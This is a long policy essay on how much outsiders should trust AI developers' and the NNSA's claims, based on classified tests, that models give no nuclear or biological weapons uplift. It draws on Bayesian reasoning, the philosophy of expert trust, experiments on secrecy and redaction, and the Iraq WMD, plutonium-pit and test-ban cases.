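Much of the information outsiders need to judge elicitation is not secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. Under it, a developer reports which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how it elicited answers, and which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. The developer also reports what would have proved its conclusion wrong, whether it wrote that down in advance, and any notable disagreement over the results. A nuclear agency could publish most of this about its own tests, for example that twelve specialists spent two months with a model without safeguards and had set the pass mark beforehand.

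*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If independent reviewers cannot examine the evidence even in confidence, a paper could mention the result as context but could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. The proposal gives a live test of weapons uplift as one example of evidence that may be too sensitive for confidential review. The table broadly supports the rule, since a claim with unknown s and h changes a reader's belief only a little. But the rule could also discard useful evidence. A nuclear agency's claim would deserve more weight if the agency showed that it had caught 30 controls out of 30, even if no outsider had seen the questions.

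### What silence means when the law requires it

In ordinary markets, people often have good reason to assume the worst when a seller says nothing. Suppose used-car sellers can prove the condition of their cars with a free inspection report. Buyers at first assume that a car without a report is average. Sellers of better-than-average cars then show their reports, so the cars without reports are worse on average, and buyers lower their estimate. This gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to show theirs. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing a report. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof of it in 1981.

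The full disclosure result depends on strong conditions. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), from a course at Duke University, shows that there is full disclosure if the audience knows that the other side has the information and if disclosure costs nothing. The audience also has to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. Players revealed good information and often withheld bad information, and many of the players receiving it were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

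Classified weapons tests meet neither of Jiang's conditions. The public often does not know whether an agency has tested a given model, and the law forbids a company to publish Restricted Data. A company must therefore keep the same things secret whether its result is excellent or terrible. Silence is equally likely in both cases, so an outsider can learn nothing from it. This helps dishonest testers, who can give the same excuse as honest ones, and deprives honest testers of the easiest way to show that they are honest.

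The excuse does not cover everything, though. The Energy Department can release some of its own information, so its silence is partly a choice, even if it has good reasons. The excuse is also weaker for facts about the testing that reveal nothing about weapons, such as the number of testers, days or positive controls. An agency might still argue that these facts would help an adversary, but if it gives no reason for withholding them, outsiders can reasonably hold that against it.

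Anthropic left out CAISI's biology results for Opus 4.5 without explaining why, which should make readers more suspicious than a missing nuclear score.

### Relying on experts nobody outside can check

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, a quality that a person or institution has or lacks. Her 2009 Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor*, pointed out that opinion polls measure only trust. A 2007 poll found that 90 percent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists, but it could not show who deserved that trust. O'Neill's practical aim is for people to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the untrustworthy. This requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the particular matter.

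In the Bayesian model, competence mostly affects s and honesty mostly affects h. Competence in a neighbouring field is not enough. NNSA staff know a great deal about warheads, so outsiders have good grounds to trust how they mark an answer about warhead physics, but getting a language model to show everything it can do is a different skill.

O'Neill also warns that checks can make experts behave better without helping the public judge them. Her example is the medical consent form. The doctor may be entirely trustworthy, but most patients cannot understand the form well enough to tell. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 raises the same problem. The internal critics probably improved the report behind it, but the public could not read what they said about any nuclear evidence. So the public can be right to withhold trust in a rule-out even when the tester is trustworthy.

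Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people cannot and should not check everything they believe. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. They spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and many of them would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. It can therefore be rational to accept a claim because you have good reason to think that someone else has good evidence for it.

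Hardwig's argument shows that secrecy alone is not a reason to reject a rule-out. Most people could not assess a nuclear design calculation even if they could see it. But he accepted that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, acts in bad faith or covers for colleagues. He added that these faults matter less among peers, who can detect them by testing the argument itself.

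Classification removes most of the peers who could check a claim. Horn writes in *Experts or Impostors* that in espionage there is "no such thing as a peer review", and the fewer people who can double-check a claim, the harder it is to judge the expert who made it. Nuclear weapons scientists do have colleagues with clearances who can review their work. But many of the people who could spot weak prompting in a test of an AI model work at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and most of them have no clearance.

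The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought laypeople could do better than defer blindly. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise such as credentials, their interests, and their track records. His method works best when the experts debate in public, but a secret test usually has one tester and no opponent, and few other experts have seen the evidence.

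The public can still learn about credentials and interests, for example that NNSA staff are qualified and that a developer makes money by releasing its model. Goldman cited research on cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for company-sponsored studies. If the whole gap were due to buried bad news, h, the chance that a company reports bad news, would be about 0.13. A rule-out from a developer with that record would lower a 20 percent prior only to 18 percent, even with a sensitive test. The true value of h is surely higher, because companies may also choose more promising drugs to study. An agency with nothing to sell should do better, although it may want to keep a good relationship with the developer.

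Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence for deciding whether to trust an expert. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 cannot judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day can see whether it was right. After enough correct predictions, the public has good reason to believe the next one.

There is no day when the public learns whether a weapons rule-out was right. If a state did use a model to solve a weapon design problem, it would hide it. If nothing happened, the model might have been harmless, or nobody might have tried to use it. The evidence behind earlier rule-outs is secret too, so outsiders cannot count how often the tester was right.

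Testers could build part of their track record publicly. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to publish predictions of how future models will perform. An agency could likewise predict which unclassified physics problems the next model will solve, and let anyone score the predictions. A good score would be evidence that the agency is skilled at judging models, and so of a higher s. It would be much weaker evidence about h, because an agency has little reason to distort a physics forecast but might have strong reasons to hide a finding that a model could help build a bomb.

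## Does secrecy make people trust a safety claim less?

By Bayes' rule, a rule-out that rests on secret evidence should change outsiders' minds only a little, but people may react quite differently. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to such a rule-out for AI weapons. The closest evidence comes from studies of foreign policy papers, a plane crash and government regulators. In those studies, people tended to value secret information when they could read it, and became more suspicious when they saw that someone was withholding part of it. Readers of a rule-out usually see the conclusion and know that the evidence is missing.

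### When people can read the secret

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested in three experiments whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. A heuristic is a rule of thumb people use instead of working through a hard question.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, played State Department advisers and said whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. According to the press account *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), support on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were labelled secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.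 Everyone had read the same facts, so swapping the labels moved the average by about half a point.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and they took opposing positions. Fifty-six students read both papers, and each student saw only one of them stamped as formerly secret. According to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, the students gave the stamped paper an average of 7.46 out of 11 for quality and the unstamped one 6.93. The Council's paper scored 8 with the stamp and 6.89 without it. If the two groups were about the same size, these averages imply that the stamp made almost no difference to the State Department paper's score. Secrecy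 may raise ratings for some agencies more than others, although with so few students the difference could be chance.

In the last experiment, people read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers explained in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, in The New York Times, that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. These readers also thought the Council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

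Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, questioned whether it is a mistake to trust secret reports more than newspaper stories, since secret reports may really be more accurate. That is a fair defence of the habit in everyday life, but the researchers assigned the labels at random to identical text, so in the experiments the label carried no information about quality. Another commenter added that the habit becomes less reliable when officials stamp too many documents secret.

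The participants could read everything, either while playing the role of officials or after the supposed declassification. The results therefore apply best to people with access, such as officials or legislators who read a classified test report and may rate it too highly because it is classified. They are a poor guide to how the public would treat a report it cannot read. The samples in the first two experiments were also small, and there seems to be no published direct replication.

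*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples on "quasi-secrecy", in which unnamed officials reveal selected secrets. It argues that such statements can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. A short announcement from a weapons agency might reassure people in a similar way, by suggesting that insiders know more than they can say. However, the study was about military action, and people who want a war to go well may be easier to reassure than people worried about a new technology.

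### When people can see the gaps

*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested how readers react when they can tell that something is missing. It used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government hid it.

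All 2,524 participants in the first study, also from Mechanical Turk, read a balanced paragraph about the two explanations. One group then read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes that seemed to hide some of the text but covered only blank space, so both groups had the same information. A control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores for stronger belief in a conspiracy.

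People might distrust redactions only because nobody explains them. To test this, the researchers ran a second study with 2,515 new participants and added a note saying that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security.

| Study and measure | Recipes only | Redacted documents | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no reason given: average belief | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.32 |
| 2014, no reason given: share believing in a conspiracy | 26% | 24% | 18% |
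| 2015, reason given: average belief | 2.64 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 2015, reason given: share believing in a conspiracy | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The fake redactions removed about 70 percent of the documents' effect in the first study and about half in the second. Giving a reason for the redactions may have helped a little, but the difference between the studies is too small to tell, and they took place more than a year apart. The researchers expected real redactions to weaken the effect more than their fake ones did.

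The redacted documents never made people more suspicious than the recipes did. On this evidence, an agency that publishes a heavily redacted report should not expect the redactions alone to leave it worse off than saying nothing. But the participants still had three readable documents full of radar data and radio traffic. A redacted report on a nuclear test might have much less readable text to offset any suspicion the redactions cause.

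Nyhan and colleagues had also expected redactions to have more effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies. They found no reliable difference, although their samples were too small to exclude a modest one. In the first study, redactions appeared to affect people without that inclination more, and in the second the pattern was reversed.

### Does openness raise trust?

Experiments on government transparency only partly support the idea that openness raises trust, as might be expected if secrecy breeds suspicion. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran three similar experiments in each of the Netherlands and South Korea. They showed people government information about how officials reached a decision, what a policy contained, or what it had achieved, and varied how complete,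 flattering and usable the information was. Openness had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Transparency and trust* calls openness a "hygiene factor", meaning that it does not raise trust, but people who are disappointed by how open a government is may trust it less.

A later Dutch study looked at regulators, which are closer to an agency that tests AI models. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators for schools, health care and financial markets. The control groups read only general information about a regulator. Other groups also read about its decision to punish a rule-breaker or let it off, and some of them learned how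 or why the regulator had decided. Reading about a decision raised trust in the school and health regulators but not in the financial one. Explaining the reasons raised trust further only for the school regulator. The sample was split into 15 groups of about 100 people, so small effects would have been hard to detect. Some of the researchers worked for the three regulators.

Full openness may be unnecessary if officials explain themselves well. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people accepted decisions more readily when officials explained their reasons, even if the explanation came after a decision made behind closed doors. Making the whole discussion public increased acceptance further only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally.

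Nuclear testers can describe their procedure more freely than their reasons, but details of procedure may do little for public trust. In an experiment on new rules of conduct at a school, reviewed in the Dutch study, explaining the reasons raised acceptance but showing the deliberations did not. Another experiment found that information about procedure did raise trust in a local government, so the question is unsettled. Neither experiment involved weapons. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness works less well for decisions involving trade-offs over human life and death.

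Telling people they could look for themselves may not increase trust either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, researchers gave some American adults general information about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, or about open government data. The information mostly made no difference to their trust in government agencies, and sometimes lowered it slightly.

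### Which reasons for secrecy do people accept?

In three survey experiments on covert action abroad, Americans slightly preferred openness, most clearly when secrecy brought no operational advantage, but they cared far more about whether the operation had worked (Myrick 2020, *Why So Secretive?*). The experiments kept the circumstances and results of each operation the same and changed only whether the government had hidden its role from the American public. When a rule-out is wrong, the public may never find out, and so lack the information that mattered most to Myrick's participants. The claims governments made about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion are an unusual case, because the public did learn that the weapons were not found.

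People's reactions to secrecy also depend on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023) randomly varied the reason the government gave for negotiating in private. People generally disliked the secrecy, but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily when it shielded the government from criticism at home. In another experiment, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, secret negotiations reduced support for trade and environmental agreements regardless of what the agreements contained.

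A developer that cites national security will probably lose less public trust than one that cites trade secrets, provided people believe the explanation. When a developer gives no reason, as with CAISI's biology results for Claude Opus 4.5, readers have to guess whether the secrecy protects the public or the company.

Opponents of a government have extra grounds for suspicion. A panel survey asked the same Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election whether it should be easier or harder for a president to keep documents secret. Their answers depended strongly on the partisan context, according to *Political Knowledge Shapes Attitudes About Presidential Secrecy*. If the same is true of rule-outs, a change of president could change who believes the NNSA even if the agency's staff and test questions stayed the same. Scandals may also do lasting damage. Maxey and Butler (2025) argue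 in *Documents and democracy* that leaders who abuse classified documents lower their own approval ratings and weaken confidence in democratic institutions as a whole.

### Whom do people want to test AI?

Pollsters often ask how worried people are about AI, which is different from asking whom they would believe. In Bayesian terms, worry affects a person's prior belief that a model is dangerous, while trust in the tester affects how far a rule-out should change that belief. How worried someone is about AI doesn't determine whether they believe a laboratory's report on a model or dismiss it as advertising.

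The Pew Research Center came closer to measuring trust in a survey published in April 2025. It asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate it effectively. Among the public, 59 percent had little or no confidence in the companies and 62 percent in the government. Among about 1,000 AI experts asked the same questions, the figures were 55 and 53 percent. The government question was about regulation, though, and someone who expects Congress to write bad AI laws might still trust a warhead scientist to judge an AI model's answers to physics questions.

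In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to conduct AI safety tests, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves. For nuclear weapons, the law limits that choice to experts with government clearance. The survey didn't measure whether people would believe independent experts who said their evidence was secret.

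### Who is missing, and how to test them

The experiments on secrecy mainly recruited members of the public, online workers and students. They did not compare them with physicists who lack clearances, specialists in testing AI models, legislators or officials of other governments. Journalists and voters often take their cue from these small groups. Pew asked AI experts about their general confidence, but not about secret evidence. Research on foreign audiences is thin too, although a British or Indian official reading an American rule-out has to decide whether to trust another country's weapons agency.

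A direct test would give several thousand adults a short news item saying that the NNSA had tested a new AI model and found that it would not significantly help a government build a nuclear weapon. Participants would estimate the probability that the model could give such help, both before and after reading the item. Researchers would randomly vary what it said about the evidence:

- the agency had published it in full
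- the agency had withheld it without explanation
- the law barred the agency from publishing it
- the developer had chosen to keep it private

Researchers would also vary who had done the testing, and tell some participants that the testers had caught 30 out of 30 positive controls. Because participants give probabilities, researchers could compare how much each person's estimate changed with the change that Bayes' rule would justify.

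Some participants should instead read that the agency had found a serious risk. If people believe a warning based on secret evidence but dismiss an all-clear based on secret evidence, they may be reacting to the tester's motives, since a warning is bad for the developer's business. If they dismiss both, secrecy itself is the more likely cause. A study with only reassuring results could not distinguish these explanations.

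The first redaction study found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 700 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. They would need about four times as many to detect whether the effect differed by that amount between the president's supporters and opponents. Specialists are harder to recruit, and with 200 of them reading each version, researchers could reliably detect only effects nearly twice as large. Each specialist should therefore judge several versions in random order.

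## What happened when governments asked for trust in secret weapons evidence before?

People in the secrecy experiments had little at stake. Governments have asked for trust in secret weapons evidence when a war, a factory or a treaty depended on it, and sometimes enough came out later to compare what officials knew with what they published. Three American cases are useful here: the 2002 claims about Iraq's weapons, a 2006 review of the plutonium in US warheads, and two studies of the nuclear test ban treaty. The questions for each case are what was secret, what the public could read, who checked the public version and what emerged afterwards.

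### Iraq's weapons, 2002

On October 1, 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly issued a classified 92-page National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the most authoritative kind of assessment they produce. Three days later George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, published a public white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). On October 11, the Senate voted to authorise war.

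The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the main judgments in the classified and public versions were almost identical in layout and substance, but that the public version left out many caveats and some dissents.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons program | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts "are active" |
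| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence chief disputed that their main purpose was to spread chemical or germ agents | "Most analysts" thought they were probably for germ weapons |
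| Germ attack on the United States | Probable if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | A potential use, with no such condition |

The aluminium tubes mattered because Iraq might have wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Of the four agencies that analysed intelligence from every source, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy and State Departments thought they probably were not. The drafters of the estimate could write "most agencies" only by counting two others that mainly collect intelligence. Readers of the white paper learned that some specialists disagreed, but not that the dissenters included the Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked.

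The white paper was milder than the estimate in places. It called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "of significant concern", while the estimate cited "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. But the committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the caveats. It also found that the white paper overstated the threat of a germ attack on American soil. The declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) state that the agencies had low confidence in their view of whether Saddam Hussein would secretly attack the United States at home.

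Officials gave the committee ordinary explanations for the changes. The official in charge of the white paper had told its drafters to avoid "we" because he did not know whose name would be on the paper. He thought the heading "Key Judgments" showed that everything below it was an assessment. The committee pointed out that a 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably". On the tubes, officials said they kept disputes between agencies out of public documents because the country being discussed might learn which cover story sounded plausible. A nuclear testing agency could give a similar reason for hiding a disagreement among its experts.

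A committee of senior White House and agency officials asked for the white paper in May, months before senators requested the estimate. When the drafters found their own summary weak, they borrowed the estimate's key judgments and removed the classified parts. The Senate committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraqi weapons. If the officials' account is right, a public summary can lose its warnings because of a style rule and a security habit, without anyone deciding to deceive. In the Bayesian model, losing those warnings lowers h, the probability that bad news reaches the public.

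Legislators could have caught the differences before the vote, because any senator could read the full estimate in a secure room in the Capitol. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* found in 2007 that 22 senators said they had read it, while the offices of 38 others said they had not or could not recall. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that no more than six senators read beyond the summary, but the intelligence committee later said that no record of readers existed. In Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, a fact-checker suspected that the figure of 22 was inflated, since by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. Either way, most senators voted based on summaries and briefings.

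Even the senators who read the estimate reached different conclusions. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war. Patrick Leahy, who also read it, voted against the war too. Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons.

Graham also asked the CIA to declassify more. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet released a few passages and said he did not want to give Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings". The White House published most of the key judgments in July 2003, after the invasion. According to the Parliament of Australia, an Australian parliamentary committee reprinted them with the words missing from the white paper highlighted, a comparison that would have been far more useful before the invasion.

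Investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or germ weapons in Iraq and no active nuclear weapons program, so the secret text was wrong as well as the public one. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence. A white paper with every caveat would have given the public a fairer idea of the doubt, but its central claim would still have been false. Even the Energy Department, one of the best-informed dissenters, was right about the tubes but wrongly agreed with the CIA that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

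The committee reached these findings because it could demand evidence. Its staff read about 15,000 pages of intelligence, then more than 30,000 further pages, and interviewed over 200 people. In October 2003 they also asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions, such as signs that Iraq had given up germ weapons. The White House refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefings, so the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had been told.

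### The plutonium in American warheads, 2006

A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage, or primary. Plutonium is radioactive, so it slowly damages its own structure, and at some age a pit might no longer work properly. The sooner that happens, the sooner the United States needs to make new ones. The NNSA wants to produce at least 80 pits a year. It provisionally estimates the cost of one of the two plants it plans to use at $25 billion.

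How much performance each type of warhead has to spare is secret. In early 2004 the campaign group Nuclear Watch asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring an independent review and an unclassified report to Congress, and Bingaman obtained it (Nuclear Watch, 2006). The NNSA assigned the review to JASON, a panel of mostly academic scientists that has long advised the government on defence. Nuclear Watch said that the NNSA had previously accepted a pit lifetime of 45 years.

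JASON took briefings between July 2004 and June 2006 on work at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. The laboratories drew their evidence from experiments on plutonium, computer simulations, and records of past underground explosions that used pits of different ages. For some experiments, they added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to their samples so that decades of damage would build up in a few years.

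The laboratories compare a margin, M, with the uncertainty, U. M is the amount by which a primary's expected performance exceeds what it needs to set off the second stage, and a pit reaches the end of its life when M has shrunk to the size of U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 a year. If U stays at 4, the pit lasts 120 years, but if U is 8, it lasts only 40. A reviewer who found that the laboratories had underestimated U could therefore greatly shorten the estimated lifetime, even if their rate of aging was correct.

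*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of the review, judged the method scientifically valid. It concluded that, with respect to plutonium aging, most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The laboratories had proposed or begun a remedy for the other types. The laboratories' own minimum for most pits was 85 years.

The 13 reviewers published their names and the formula, but kept the figures for each warhead in a classified report. They also publicly acknowledged that, for warheads with small margins, different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes. They added that the relevance of some measurements of plutonium's strength was unclear, because the measurements came from conditions unlike those inside an exploding warhead.

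People outside the laboratories could use the public text in arguments about new factories. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited it in the footnotes of a letter about the pit program.

The Los Alamos Study Group (2012), another campaign group, drew attention to a Livermore article reporting that plutonium in pits was stable for at least 150 years. JASON was more cautious in a short letter of November 2019, which the NNSA (2020) passed to the Senate. Experiments had found changes in aged plutonium but no signs of an impending problem. JASON complained that the laboratories had not given the research enough priority, and urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible". The public could read this recommendation, which helped the NNSA justify its plans, but the detailed findings behind it were in a secret appendix.

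Congress then commissioned a full study, which JASON completed in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group that opposes the pit program, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act, the NNSA blacked out all the findings. Every page of the redacted copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is marked "Unclassified", and the code on the blank pages refers to the law's exemption for internal deliberations, not the one for classified information.

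In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding questioned whether the NNSA was hiding conclusions that did not support its urgency. His suspicion was reasonable, since secrecy law did not explain why the NNSA had withheld the documents. On August 7 the NNSA released the summary but withheld the full study, Liang reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026).

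Spaulding had guessed partly right. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far do not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. But it also advised the government to establish pit production in case aging causes problems later. Spaulding's response to the release left out this advice and said the study had found that aging posed no risk to the existing stockpile, a stronger claim than JASON made. The laboratories are due to update their assessments for each warhead by fiscal year 2030. Now that the summary is public, readers can use it to correct both the NNSA's claims of urgency and its critics' claims of safety.

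### The test ban treaty, 2002 and 2012

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate declined to ratify it in 1999. Among other objections, opponents doubted that the country could keep its warheads reliable without test explosions, or that it could catch other countries testing in secret. Much of the evidence on both questions is classified.

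John Shalikashvili, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported to Congress on the nuclear test ban treaty and then asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical issues, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Scientific Panel Defends CTBT*. The 11-member panel included three former directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. Members with clearances could use classified material, but the panel wrote its report for the public. In July 2002 it concluded that the main technical concerns were "all manageable", as quoted in Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002). It also found that the United States could maintain its warheads without explosive tests and could detect foreign tests better than most people supposed.

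The 2002 report did not reopen the Senate debate. President George W. Bush never asked senators to reconsider the treaty, according to a 2013 article by Pierce Corden. In 2009 the Obama administration said it would ask them, and requested an update of the report. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012), written by a new panel, found the means of maintaining the warheads without explosions "better now than anticipated by the 2002 Report". The panel accepted that there were legitimate concerns about sustaining those capabilities, but said they did not come from technical limits, according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

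The National Academies intended the update to inform a future Senate debate, but that debate never came, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. This doesn't show that the reports failed to persuade senators, because no president asked them to vote again. The reports publicly answered the technical objections. They could not answer political ones, such as whether rival countries would also ratify the treaty, and ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

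The 2012 panel also checked the 2002 panel's forecast and published the result. This gave the public a small track record for judging the Academies' work, of the kind Goldman recommended. The check was not fully independent, since the same institution produced both reports.

### Who wrote the public version

| Case | Secret | Published | Who checked | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Full estimate with its dissents | White paper with fewer caveats | A few senators before the vote, a Senate committee in 2004 | Both texts were wrong |
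| Pits, 2006 | Margins for each warhead | Short report by the reviewers | JASON | Some aging effects, but no threat to present performance |
| Test ban, 2002 and 2012 | Warhead and monitoring data | Full reports by the panels | The panels, with the second reviewing the first | Better capabilities than forecast, but no new Senate vote |

In the pits and treaty cases, people from outside the responsible agency read secret evidence and then wrote the public report. The Iraq white paper came from the agencies whose judgments it presented, and its drafters did not know whose name would be on it. Anthropic's nuclear findings are weaker than the white paper in one respect, because its drafters had the classified estimate, while Anthropic had only the NNSA's summary.

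Outside reviewers can still be wrong. JASON worked under contract to the NNSA and relied on what the laboratories' scientists showed it. If the laboratories had misread their old explosion records, JASON might have repeated the mistake. This case doesn't settle whether outside reviewers with security clearances could do better with AI models.

Published dissent does not distinguish the cases as neatly, because the Academies publish consensus reports and JASON's public texts record no disagreement among its members. The problem with Iraq was that experts disagreed in the secret text and the public could not see who they were or, with the drones, that they disagreed at all. A nuclear agency could avoid this without disclosing any test questions by reporting, for example, that two of its twelve testers thought a model gave significant uplift.

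Someone also has to compare the public version with the secret one before people act on it. The senators who read the Iraq estimate could do this, but they could not quote the missing passages because those were classified, and Graham had to ask Tenet for permission. To warn the public, they would have needed the right to say that the white paper left out dissents, even without describing them. Current rules on what legislators may see and say vary by committee and by kind of secret.

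The evidence that the pit and treaty reviews were right is weaker than the evidence that the Iraq claims were wrong. Investigators could search Iraq for weapons, but nobody has exploded an old pit to see whether JASON was right. So far, later studies have mostly agreed with the earlier ones. Much about these cases also became public, and there may be other secret claims, right or wrong, that never came out.

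Tenet's agencies were warning about a threat, and when they dropped caveats the threat looked more certain. But a developer announcing a rule-out is reassuring the public about a product it wants to sell, so missing caveats would tend to make the product look safer. An error that overstated the product's safety might also never come to light.

Reviewers of AI models would also have less time. JASON could spend two years on pits because the plutonium would hardly change. In just under two years, from March 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic went from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. It released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after it published the system card for Mythos 5.1. A review as slow as JASON's would usually finish after the developer had replaced the model.

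Part of JASON's approach could still work for AI models, even though they change so fast. Before it judged how long plutonium pits would last, JASON did two studies of whether the laboratories were measuring the right properties and whether artificially aged plutonium was a fair substitute for old plutonium. Reviewers could likewise examine an agency's AI tests once, and the agency could then apply the approved method to each new model. The approval would need renewing, because a test that worked on one generation of models could fail on the next. JASON warned of a similar problem in 2019, when it said the laboratories' computer codes might no longer be valid for pits older than those they were built on. The NNSA has published no outside review of its AI testing method for any generation of models.

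## Which legislators, courts and foreign governments can see the evidence?

Any senator could read the secret Iraq estimate before the 2002 vote. Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their constitutional office entitles them to classified information, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. How much they see in practice depends largely on their committees, and so on the party leaders who fill the seats, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). The armed services committees oversee the NNSA, and the Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to keep the committees responsible for its nuclear work informed about it. Those committees could therefore ask for the NNSA's results on Claude, though none appears to have said publicly that it has.

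### Congress has access but few people to use it

A member of Congress who gets a classified test report also needs someone who can judge it. Each representative may have no more than two staff with clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Senators have the same limit, but those on certain national security committees may have one more, and senators can ask their party leader for a waiver. These staff have to cover every classified subject that reaches the office, so few offices are likely to use one of the places for a specialist in testing AI models.

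A representative's personal staff cannot get access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a tightly restricted category that covers much intelligence about foreign weapons programs. Committee staff have a better chance of access, but the chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which of their jobs need a clearance.

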